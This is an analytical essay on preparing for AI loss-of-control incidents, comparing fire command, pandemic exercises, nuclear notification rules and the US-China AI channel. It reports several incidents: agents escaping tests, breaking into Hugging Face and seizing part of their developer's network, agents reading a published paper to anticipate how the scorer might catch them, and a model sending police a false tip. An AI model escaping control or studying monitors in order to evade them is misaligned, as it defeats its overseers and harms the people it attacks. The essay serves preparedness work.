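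An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. One example is a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control but failed to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for each relevant scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps and overlaps. It could restrict access to the plans while sharing the scenarios widely.

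Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on cooperation. Players had to contribute enough money together to avert a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. He argues that uncertainty about what others will do has the same effect on AI safety. The experiments make this plausible, but the players were unsure about the threshold, whereas a registry would mostly reveal other people's intentions.

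He would encourage serious plans by rewarding them with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. He concedes that organisations could file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. He still thinks it is better to start with an imperfect scheme now than to wait for a perfect one, and that it could begin in one country with a few willing participants.

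The July attack is a fair test of the proposal. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's log, the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked the work. If Hugging Face had filed a plan that relied on those models, and their providers had filed their rules for security work, a reviewer could have spotted the conflict and arranged access for defenders in advance. Hugging Face also didn't know for days whose agents had attacked it. People working through a shared scenario about an agent of unknown origin would have asked which developers should check their logs, and how soon.

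The registry would have done little about the failures inside OpenAI. The company would presumably have filed a plan to stop its tests if agents reached the internet. But a plan only helps if someone notices its trigger, and OpenAI's staff took the crash of 4 July for an ordinary outage. The bond has a related weakness. A company that risks losing money for ignoring a trigger has a reason to define the trigger narrowly or look for it less carefully.

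Keeping response plans secret would also matter. Some of the July agents used the published paper about their test to work out how the scorer might catch them. Agents that could read a developer's response plan might use it in the same way, so the plans should stay out of training data and off any network that agents under test could reach.

Mengesha's filings would list triggers, actions and resources. They should also state how long each action takes, including at night and on weekends. A reviewer could then compare those times with the hazard's doubling time in the scenario and identify plans that are too slow, such as one that begins with a meeting when there is no time to hold it. The reviewer could also check whether one organization's plan would block another's. For example, a cloud company might plan to cut off a suspect network immediately, while the developer plans to send its shutdown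 command over that network.

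## Who is in charge, and what rehearsals show

A plan that begins with a meeting needs someone who can call it and someone who can make the final decision if participants disagree. Emergency services usually settled who had these powers after a disaster in which several organisations responded and each followed its own chief.

### One commander at a wildfire

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in southern California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 homes in thirteen days. Crews came from city, county, state and federal services. Their radios often couldn't reach one another, the services had different names for the same equipment, and nobody had clear authority to move a fire engine from one service's fire to another's. Congress paid the US Forest Service to work with Californian fire services on the problem, and together they developed the Incident Command System during the 1970s.

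Under this system, one incident commander sets the objectives for everyone at the scene. Operations staff do the work, planning staff track the situation and draft the next plan, logistics staff find supplies, and finance staff record the costs. No supervisor should have more than about seven direct reports. The first officer to arrive takes command, however junior, and fills all the roles until someone better qualified formally takes over, so there is always somebody in charge. If a fire crosses from county to federal land, the leaders of both services form a unified command and agree on a single plan, though each keeps authority over their own staff.

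In 2003 President Bush told federal agencies to use the Incident Command System for emergencies of every kind, and made federal preparedness grants to states conditional on adopting it. It probably does not suit every kind. The disaster researchers Buck, Trainor and Aguirre concluded in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006) that it works best among people who already belong to one community and are doing routine work. Firefighters fit that description, but the engineers, cloud companies, FBI agents and victims in an AI incident would mostly be strangers to one another, and little of the work would be routine.

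Appointing a commander also doesn't help if people misunderstand the event. When OpenAI's internal service crashed on 4 July 2026, the response had leaders, but they thought they were dealing with an outage.

### Police, firefighters and no chief

The US government divides the response to computer attacks among several agencies. An explanation of the 2016 directive PPD-41, quoted in Government Technology, compares a cyber incident to arson, with the FBI as the police and the Department of Homeland Security as the firefighters. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads a third group, which works out what the attack means and what else might be coming. CISA's *DHS Role in Cyber Incident Response* explains that the work is divided because no single agency has all the authority, capabilities and expertise that a significant incident requires.

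The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lets senior National Security Council committees, or any two of the agencies that normally take part, order the formation of a Unified Coordination Group for a significant incident. The agencies must form one if the incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. Private companies can join. But the group has no equivalent of the fire service's commander, because each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise.

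This is tolerable when an incident lasts for weeks. The government formed such a group in December 2020, after Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. The intruders had been inside some networks for months, so a few days of coordination made little difference. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the operation after finding the intruders in its own systems.

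The directive fits AI control incidents poorly in two ways. First, it covers only events that endanger computers, networks or the information on them. The July attack on Hugging Face qualifies, but the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police probably doesn't, so no agency would automatically take the lead in responding to it.

Second, federal responders generally defer to the "affected entity", the organisation that the incident hit, on when to tell other affected companies and the public. In July, OpenAI's agents also took over part of OpenAI's own network, which made the company both a victim and the source of the attack. Taken literally, the directive would let such a company decide when other victims are told. An AI version should not give that decision to whoever was running the agents, even if they were also a victim.

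### China's four phases

China has a more unified system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the early 2000s known as "One Plan, Three Systems", which combines emergency plans with institutions, procedures and laws. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Local governments normally take charge first, and higher levels take over as an emergency becomes more severe or crosses boundaries.

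This system already covers AI. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area needing monitoring and prevention. That September a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten incident categories, four severity levels and measures for each of the four phases.

A clear chain of command can delay a warning if local officials need permission to give it. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan said on state television that his government could release information about the new coronavirus only after receiving authorisation.

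When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might delete emails and important business data. This was fairly easy because the state was telling its own organisations what they could install. Stopping a private developer's training run would be harder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese AI rules have mainly addressed harmful content and ordinary security.

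Their own proposal is preventive. Regulators would require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits beforehand to specific safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. For the response, they suggest that developers restrict access to the model, that computing providers cut off the hardware it runs on, and that experts approved in advance help with repairs. The people who would have to switch the model off mostly work for companies, even in a country with such a strong central government.

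### Who holds what in an AI incident

The same is true in the United States, where control of the technology and legal authority are further apart.

| Needed in the response | Who has it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights and the off switch | The developer, or whoever runs a copy |
| Records of what the agents did and wrote | The developer |
| Records of a break-in | The victim |
| The hardware, if an agent has moved elsewhere | A cloud provider |
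| Search warrants and subpoenas | Courts, prosecutors and some agencies |
| Orders to evacuate people | Mainly state and local governments |
| Official contact with other governments | The federal government |

The federal practices of October 2026 do not change this division. The Vanguard USA reports that the company running the agents sets the shutdown policy, keeps the evidence and chooses whether to share details of a control incident with the government. A victim may have even less information. The security executive writing in TechRadar notes that when an outside vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the record of its steps, and he advises companies to keep their own logs.

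Nuclear power also divides authority between a company and the state. The operator runs the plant and public officials decide whether to evacuate, but the regulator has inspectors on site and staff who understand reactors. Even so, the division can break down. On 12 March 2011, workers at Fukushima were pumping seawater into reactor 1 to cool it. A senior company official at the prime minister's office telephoned the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop because the prime minister hadn't yet approved. Yoshida quietly told his staff to ignore what he was about to say, then loudly ordered them to stop, and they kept pumping.

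Yoshida was right about the reactor, but a government can't rely on people to disobey only the wrong orders. It would be better to give the person at the controls written authority to take urgent protective action without asking permission. AI developers could give the same authority to the engineer on duty. Officials would still make the decisions that affect everyone else, and would need their own source of information to make them well.

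The White House hasn't yet filled that gap. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the task force's job as coordinating with agencies and writing a report that covers risks, standards and the dangers of too much regulation. The report could recommend a lead agency for AI incidents, but an incident may happen before the report is finished.

### Two pandemic exercises

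Rehearsals are the usual way to find such gaps. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. In a functional exercise, they work from their usual offices and send real requests to one another, but don't move patients or equipment.

The US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise, in August 2019 after months of preparatory sessions. In the scenario, a new flu virus from China reached Chicago and spread across the country, and was forecast to make 110 million people ill and kill 586,000. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with twelve states and many hospitals and local health departments.

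The draft report that October described confusion about which federal agency was in charge and whether the health department had the legal authority and money to lead. States didn't know how to request supplies, and American manufacturers couldn't produce enough protective equipment. All of these problems came back within months. In March 2020, FEMA, the disaster agency, took over leadership of the federal COVID-19 response from the health department. States competed for masks because the federal government had handed out most of those in the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and replaced few of them.

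The exercise came five months before the virus arrived, which was too late to build the factories needed to fix the supply of masks, but not too late to decide who was in charge.

Britain rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in October 2016, more than three years before Covid-19. Exercise Cygnus involved more than 900 people over three days and was set in the pandemic's seventh week. Its report concluded that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient for such a pandemic. It found that organisations had their own plans but no overall picture of how these fitted together, and that social care would struggle to take the patients hospitals needed to discharge. The report listed 22 lessons, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that only eight were complete by June 2020, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work.

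The exercise did lead officials to draft emergency legislation for a flu pandemic, which helped the government put the Coronavirus Act before Parliament quickly in March 2020. Once written, officials can keep a draft bill until they need it, whereas extra capacity in care homes needs money every year.

Cygnus also rehearsed only part of the problem. By the seventh week of its scenario the virus was everywhere, so the players practised coping with the sick and the dead and had no reason to ask whether they could have stopped the spread. Flu topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the resulting preparations did not anticipate a virus that spread through people without symptoms. Earlier in 2016, the government had run a smaller exercise, Alice, that was more relevant to Covid-19. It used a coronavirus, MERS, and raised questions about quarantine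 and contact tracing.

### The best-prepared country

In October 2019 the United States ranked first of 195 countries in the Global Health Security Index, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain ranked second. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, using public information on things such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans. The United States and Britain then had more deaths per head from COVID-19 than many countries ranked far below them.

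Early studies found that the scores were poor predictors. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between the scores and how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. But comparing reported deaths makes rich countries look worse, because they have older populations and count deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used estimated excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores did do better on average. Some of the team had worked on the index and so had an interest in the result, but the adjustments are reasonable. The United States still did much worse than its score implied.

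A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no clear link between preparedness scores and infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense because even a health department with excellent laboratories needs people to believe what it tells them. The preparedness index had given the United States a very low mark for public confidence in government, but high marks in other categories outweighed it. An average is a bad measure of preparedness if one missing part can ruin the whole response.

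### Fantasy documents

The American sociologist Lee Clarke offers a harsher explanation of why good plans fail, arguing in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that many disaster plans are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for disasters nobody has experience of handling, and the plans mainly serve to persuade regulators, the public and often the organisation itself that it has the danger under control. The writers may sincerely believe the plan because nothing has ever tested it.

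One of his examples is the plan for oil spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound. The oil companies' consortium had told regulators it could get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the response barge was under repair and its equipment was not on board. The barge took more than twelve hours to arrive, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

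Clarke also noticed that these plans often depend on a false comparison. American civil defence planners treated evacuating cities before a nuclear war as a larger version of evacuating for a hurricane. A utility on Long Island made similar assumptions about an accident at its Shoreham nuclear plant, even though there were few roads and many people who weren't at risk would probably have left too. The comparisons made an unknown situation seem familiar and gave planners unjustified confidence in their plans.

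His argument is hard to apply before a disaster, because a fantasy document and a sound plan can look the same on paper. But a reader can check whether anyone has carried out each step, how long it took, whether the equipment exists, and who answers the phone at night. The argument can also be too harsh, because a plan for something that has never happened has to contain some guesses, and writing it may introduce people who would otherwise first meet in the crisis.

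The consequences of failing a rehearsal also matter. American nuclear plants hold a full exercise with state and local authorities every two years, which federal staff observe and evaluate. If the NRC finds that the emergency arrangements no longer give reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and the problems are not corrected within four months, it decides whether the reactor must shut down. No one had a comparable shutdown power to use when lessons from Cygnus were left unfinished.

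### Rehearsing an AI emergency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes the most detailed public rehearsal of an AI emergency. The researchers ran the same two-hour scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times from the spring of 2025. Players acted as the president's most senior security advisers. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. In the fourth run, all the players were officials.

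In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that AI agents with unknown goals were acting on their own, spreading through systems around the world and taking control of factories.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If no one controlled the agents, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response needed a week later. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening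 the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In all four runs the players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. In one run, players realised that the agents might also have compromised the telephones and networks they planned to use. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by the second half, and wanted a detailed plan in place before any such crisis.

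The scenario pushes players towards that conclusion, because by the second half the agents are already everywhere. The exercise also can't show that the measures the players wanted would work, since no plan succeeded or failed. Smith and colleagues present the results as a list of things to investigate and intend to rerun the scenario with some of the missing capabilities added. That would be a better test. Adding a player for the AI developer would also help, because all the players represented the government and the developer would hold the logs.

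The finding about blame has held up well. In July 2026, Hugging Face spent days without knowing whose agents had broken in. They belonged to an American company running a test. The same delay would have been much more dangerous if the target had been a power company during a dispute with China.

CISA has rehearsed something closer to an ordinary cyberattack. In June 2024 it brought more than 50 specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security, and it held a larger one that September. The exercises led to the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025, which describes what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an attack or a weakness and what CISA will do with the information. The plan is usable by Clarke's standard, because it covers tasks that CISA's staff already perform. But it mainly treats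 the AI system as the target of an attack, and it contains little about who can order a company's own agents stopped if they escape.

More exercises may follow. Participants at NIST's May workshop discussed tabletop exercises on failures of AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Federal agencies' security chiefs are also preparing their second governmentwide exercise, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*, though it isn't specifically about AI.

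### Choosing what to prepare

Relying on a single scenario can mislead planners, as it did in Britain with flu. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government used for national planning in the 2000s involved terrorism. To avoid such narrow planning, Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible and asking which government capabilities are useful across many of them. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners would ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers the government could use to stop it.

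They drew up 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. For each pair, a rater judges whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. So far the team has rated only 13 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and it gives the numbers little weight.

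All but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation. In the worst loss-of-control scenarios, 12 were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still fail. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities, because it helps in so many crises. But when the team counted only capabilities that would change the outcome, coordination qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 per cent.

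Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend that governments decide now which institution will lead in each class of crisis, which takes few resources. This is good advice, and the Crimson Contagion exercise supports it. But their figures also suggest that even a well-chosen leader could do little to limit the damage without a way to contain the model.

The leader would also need to know when to start. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended a shared definition, formal procedures for raising the alarm inside companies, and regular exercises to test them. The October practices have since provided a federal definition of a control incident and recommended drills, but they don't set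 a threshold.

### What the companies rehearse

AI companies have begun to hold their own exercises. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were working through what might follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that much of the discussion was about how the public and politicians would react, and that the companies hoped to influence the resulting laws. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* adds that they also discussed how to educate Congress. Some people in the industry expected a major incident within six to twelve months.

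OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Its spokesperson didn't say what the scenarios were or what the teams had learned. The company may well run good technical drills too, but outsiders can't tell. A company has good reason to prepare for angry politicians, but doing so protects the company and doesn't help a hospital that has lost power.

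In a more useful exercise, someone from a company like Hugging Face would call each major developer late on a Saturday and ask whether the agents in the company's servers belonged to that developer. The developer's regular night staff would answer, using real logs. An outside observer would time how long each developer took to say yes or no, and then how long it took to stop the agents. In July 2026, the first answer took five days. A developer that took more than an hour would have to fix the problem and repeat the test on a night the observer chose.

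## Warning other countries

When an incident crosses a border, the person who most needs the warning may work for a foreign government, which may suspect the accident was deliberate. The Soviet Union's silence after Chernobyl is the best-known failure to warn other countries, and it led to the rules nuclear states still use.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On Monday morning, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Managers suspected a leak at their own plant and evacuated most of the staff. Then stations elsewhere in Sweden reported high readings, and the winds and the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged Soviet reactor. Officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats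 they knew of no accident, but that evening Soviet television admitted one in a statement a few sentences long.

The delay mattered to neighbouring countries because a dose of ordinary iodine, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, works best if people take it before they are exposed. Poland began giving it to children on 29 April, three days after the explosion.

Five months after the Chernobyl accident, IAEA members adopted two conventions. Under the notification convention, a government must tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and its protective measures. Each member also names a contact point available at all hours. Under the assistance convention, a country can ask others for experts and equipment, and they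 must promptly say whether they can help.

The notification convention leaves a lot to the judgement of the government that had the accident. It sets no deadline in hours for warning other countries, and nobody can fine a government that fails to warn them. The duty applies only if the release could matter for radiological safety in another country, and the text doesn't define how large that release would have to be.

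In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel. Wind models pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses such fuel at Mayak. Russia's state nuclear company denied any accident there, and no government ever admitted to being the source. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report the release. Other countries still learned of it from their own detectors, as they had after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

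### The 24-hour rule for disease

Doctors in Guangdong, in southern China, saw the first cases of SARS in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003, after the WHO had heard rumours and asked about them. International rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Ten days after China's report, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

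The revised International Health Regulations, with their four questions and 24-hour deadline, were meant to prevent a repeat and apply to any disease. They also let the WHO act on unofficial reports. If the WHO asks a government about a rumour, the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

The warning system worked only in part in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 the city's health commission posted a notice online about 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. WHO staff found the notice and, because the WHO could use unofficial sources, asked China for confirmation the next day. China replied on 3 January, reporting 44 cases.

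But it couldn't make China share everything it knew. On the day of that reply, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Chinese laboratories worked out the virus's genetic sequence in early January, but it wasn't made public until 11 January, when one team published it through a colleague in Australia. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. A government can meet the deadline for a first message and still leave out the facts that other countries need most.

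As the International Health Regulations require, South Africa told the WHO on 24 November 2021 about a new coronavirus variant its scientists had found, later named Omicron. The next day Britain announced a halt to flights from six southern African countries, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, on 19 and 23 November.

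The governments that imposed the bans gained a little time. If infections double every 2.5 days and a ban stops nine in ten infected travellers, the outbreak starts at a tenth of the size it would otherwise have been and needs log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings to make up the difference. This takes roughly eight days, enough to give some booster doses. The delay helped the countries that imposed the bans, but southern Africa lost its tourists.

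### When silence is cheaper

The Omicron bans illustrate a general problem with early warnings. A government that gives one suffers for it immediately, while other countries get most of the benefit.

Suppose that reporting an incident would bring restrictions costing a country C. If it keeps quiet and others find out, it pays C plus a further cost R for having hidden the incident, such as lost trust or sanctions. If the chance of others finding out is q, silence is cheaper on average when

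q × (C + R) < C

which means that q is below C/(C + R). If concealment doubles the total cost, silence pays whenever the chance of discovery is below a half. Governments don't usually calculate like this, and many report because they want to protect people. The formula also leaves out any help that a warning might bring. But it shows why the same rule can work for one hazard and fail for another.

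Other countries are almost certain to detect a large release of radiation, so the Soviet Union gained only two days by staying silent about Chernobyl. They are also likely to discover a new disease, but that may take weeks. They can make silence less attractive by improving their detection, punishing concealment, or reducing the harm a country suffers for reporting honestly. The International Health Regulations attempt the last of these by requiring countries to justify travel restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice, but this did not stop the travel bans of 2021.

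### Showing that an accident is not an attack

A government can also use a warning to tell another government that an alarming event was not deliberate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August.

The hotline began as a teleprinter, not the red telephone of popular accounts, because written messages are easier to translate and harder to misunderstand. Military staff and translators run the American terminal at the Pentagon around the clock, and the two sides exchange test messages every hour. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean. US carriers launched aircraft towards the area, close to Soviet ships. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet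 premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going only to help the *Liberty*.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. This agreement is an unusually good model for AI because it covers incidents that the owner cannot yet explain and requires the owner to act as well as warn.

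The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with much smaller dangers. Soviet and American warships had been shadowing each other and sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to signal their intentions, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and to meet every year to review recent incidents. Officers on both sides credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters. It probably helped that the people at the meetings were sailors, who could discuss particular manoeuvres without having to address the wider rivalry.

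The United States and Russia exchange routine messages through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Duty officers at the US State Department and the Russian defence ministry send each other notices that arms agreements require, such as warnings of missile launches. In 2013 the two governments added notices about cyber incidents that might look like an attack. The centres remained in use after relations collapsed. In November 2024 Russia used them to notify the United States shortly before firing a new missile at Ukraine.

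A warning to another country has to reach the people there who monitor for attacks. In December 1994 Norway told Russia and other countries that it planned to launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. When the rocket took off on 25 January 1995, it looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. Officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he could use to order a nuclear strike, and it took them several minutes to be sure that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

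### The calls that China did not answer

American officials have had less success reaching China in a crisis. On 1 April 2001, a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. The US ambassador spent hours trying to find someone in Beijing who would talk to him.

The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. But Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two presidents agreed to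 restore military contacts in November 2023.

One common explanation is that Chinese officers can't speak for the government until its leaders have agreed on a position. Another is that China thinks such lines encourage American ships and aircraft to take risks near its coast. Whatever the reason, a working line is of little use if the person at the other end isn't authorized or willing to answer.

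### What the US and China have agreed on AI

The agreement on an AI channel is very short. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical on both points but uses "AI" instead of "SI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

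The Chinese text also commits the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) gives no date for either arrangement. Analysts told CBS that the summit's working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and Chinese governments would each be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving their own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion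 carried out with AI or a market crash. Different people would need to handle the alert in each case.

President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese account also promised more cooperation on AI, but the United States had not published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump later spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations".

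The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently in the interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and "major" operations at another. A cyberattack that switched off one substation might be covered by the first version but not the second.

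Xi's reported remarks and Bessent's account of the meeting left the questions about the incident channel open. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but AsiaOne's report links that meeting to tariffs and the trade truce.

| Arrangement | What prompts a message | Who answers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | The leaders' judgement | Staff at both ends, day and night | Up to the leaders |
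| Notification convention, 1986 | A release that could affect safety in another country | Contact points in each country and at the IAEA, day and night | Further details and replies to questions |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Events listed in agreements, such as missile launches | Duty officers at both ends, day and night | Depends on the agreement |
| Health regulations, in force since 2007 | Two yes answers to four questions, or a listed disease | National contact points and the WHO, day and night | Further reports; replies to the WHO within 24 hours |
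| US–China AI channel, 2026 | A "serious incident", not publicly defined | Not announced | Not announced |

The nuclear hotline worked without a definition of a crisis, so a warning system doesn't necessarily need one. But the two leaders would recognise a nuclear crisis without being told. For AI incidents, a duty officer would need a definition to decide whether to wake anyone up. Harm is a poor trigger, because an agent that enters a power company's network and damages nothing could still frighten the government on the other side. An easier trigger to judge would be unauthorised access by one country's AI agents to the other's systems, whether or not they did damage.

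### Nobody outside may see it

The mix of radioactive substances in the air can indicate what kind of facility released them, and weather records show where that air came from. An outbreak becomes visible more slowly, when patients arrive at foreign hospitals and laboratories compare the genetic sequences of their viruses.

An AI agent may leave no comparable trail. The victim sees a login or a request, often from a rented server that could be in any country. An Anthropic model's visa applications presumably looked much like other incomplete ones, and Hoefer notes that the company reported them itself. Even when a victim detects a break-in, it may not know who is responsible, as Hugging Face found in July. The proof is usually in the developer's logs. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that the public learned of the recent incidents only through disclosures by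 developers, victims and government evaluators, and through independent research.

In the formula, q is much lower for an AI incident than for a reactor accident, so the temptation to keep quiet is stronger. Chip controls add to that temptation. Global Times reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese official who had to report an escaped AI agent might reasonably fear that the US would use the report to justify its next restriction. The two governments could promise not to use a prompt warning as grounds for new trade measures, much as the FAA promises leniency to pilots, but their promise would be harder to believe because no court could enforce it.

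A government also can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. In 1986, Chernobyl's managers first told Moscow that the reactor was intact. The US government would depend on developers to report AI incidents, and no federal law yet gives them a deadline for doing so. In 2026, OpenAI itself told Australia about the access to the country's Medicare portal, and GovAI reports that the company also notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's systems, the company would probably have told Washington first, and officials there would have needed time to decide what to tell Beijing.

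Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A denial would not be very convincing, because a government caught spying would also deny it. The government giving the warning would be more persuasive if it named the affected machines, listed the stolen credentials so that the victim could cancel them, and said when the activity would stop. The victim could check all of that within hours. This would show that the other government controlled the agents, but not that it hadn't sent them. Logs from before the agents escaped would be better evidence of an accident, but they might reveal how the model works or how to break into the victim's systems.

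American officials would also need to avoid presuming they know an incident's source. According to Frudd, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate. An official who shared Bessent's presumption could mistake an American developer's accident for a Chinese attack and use the channel to accuse China instead of asking it about the incident.

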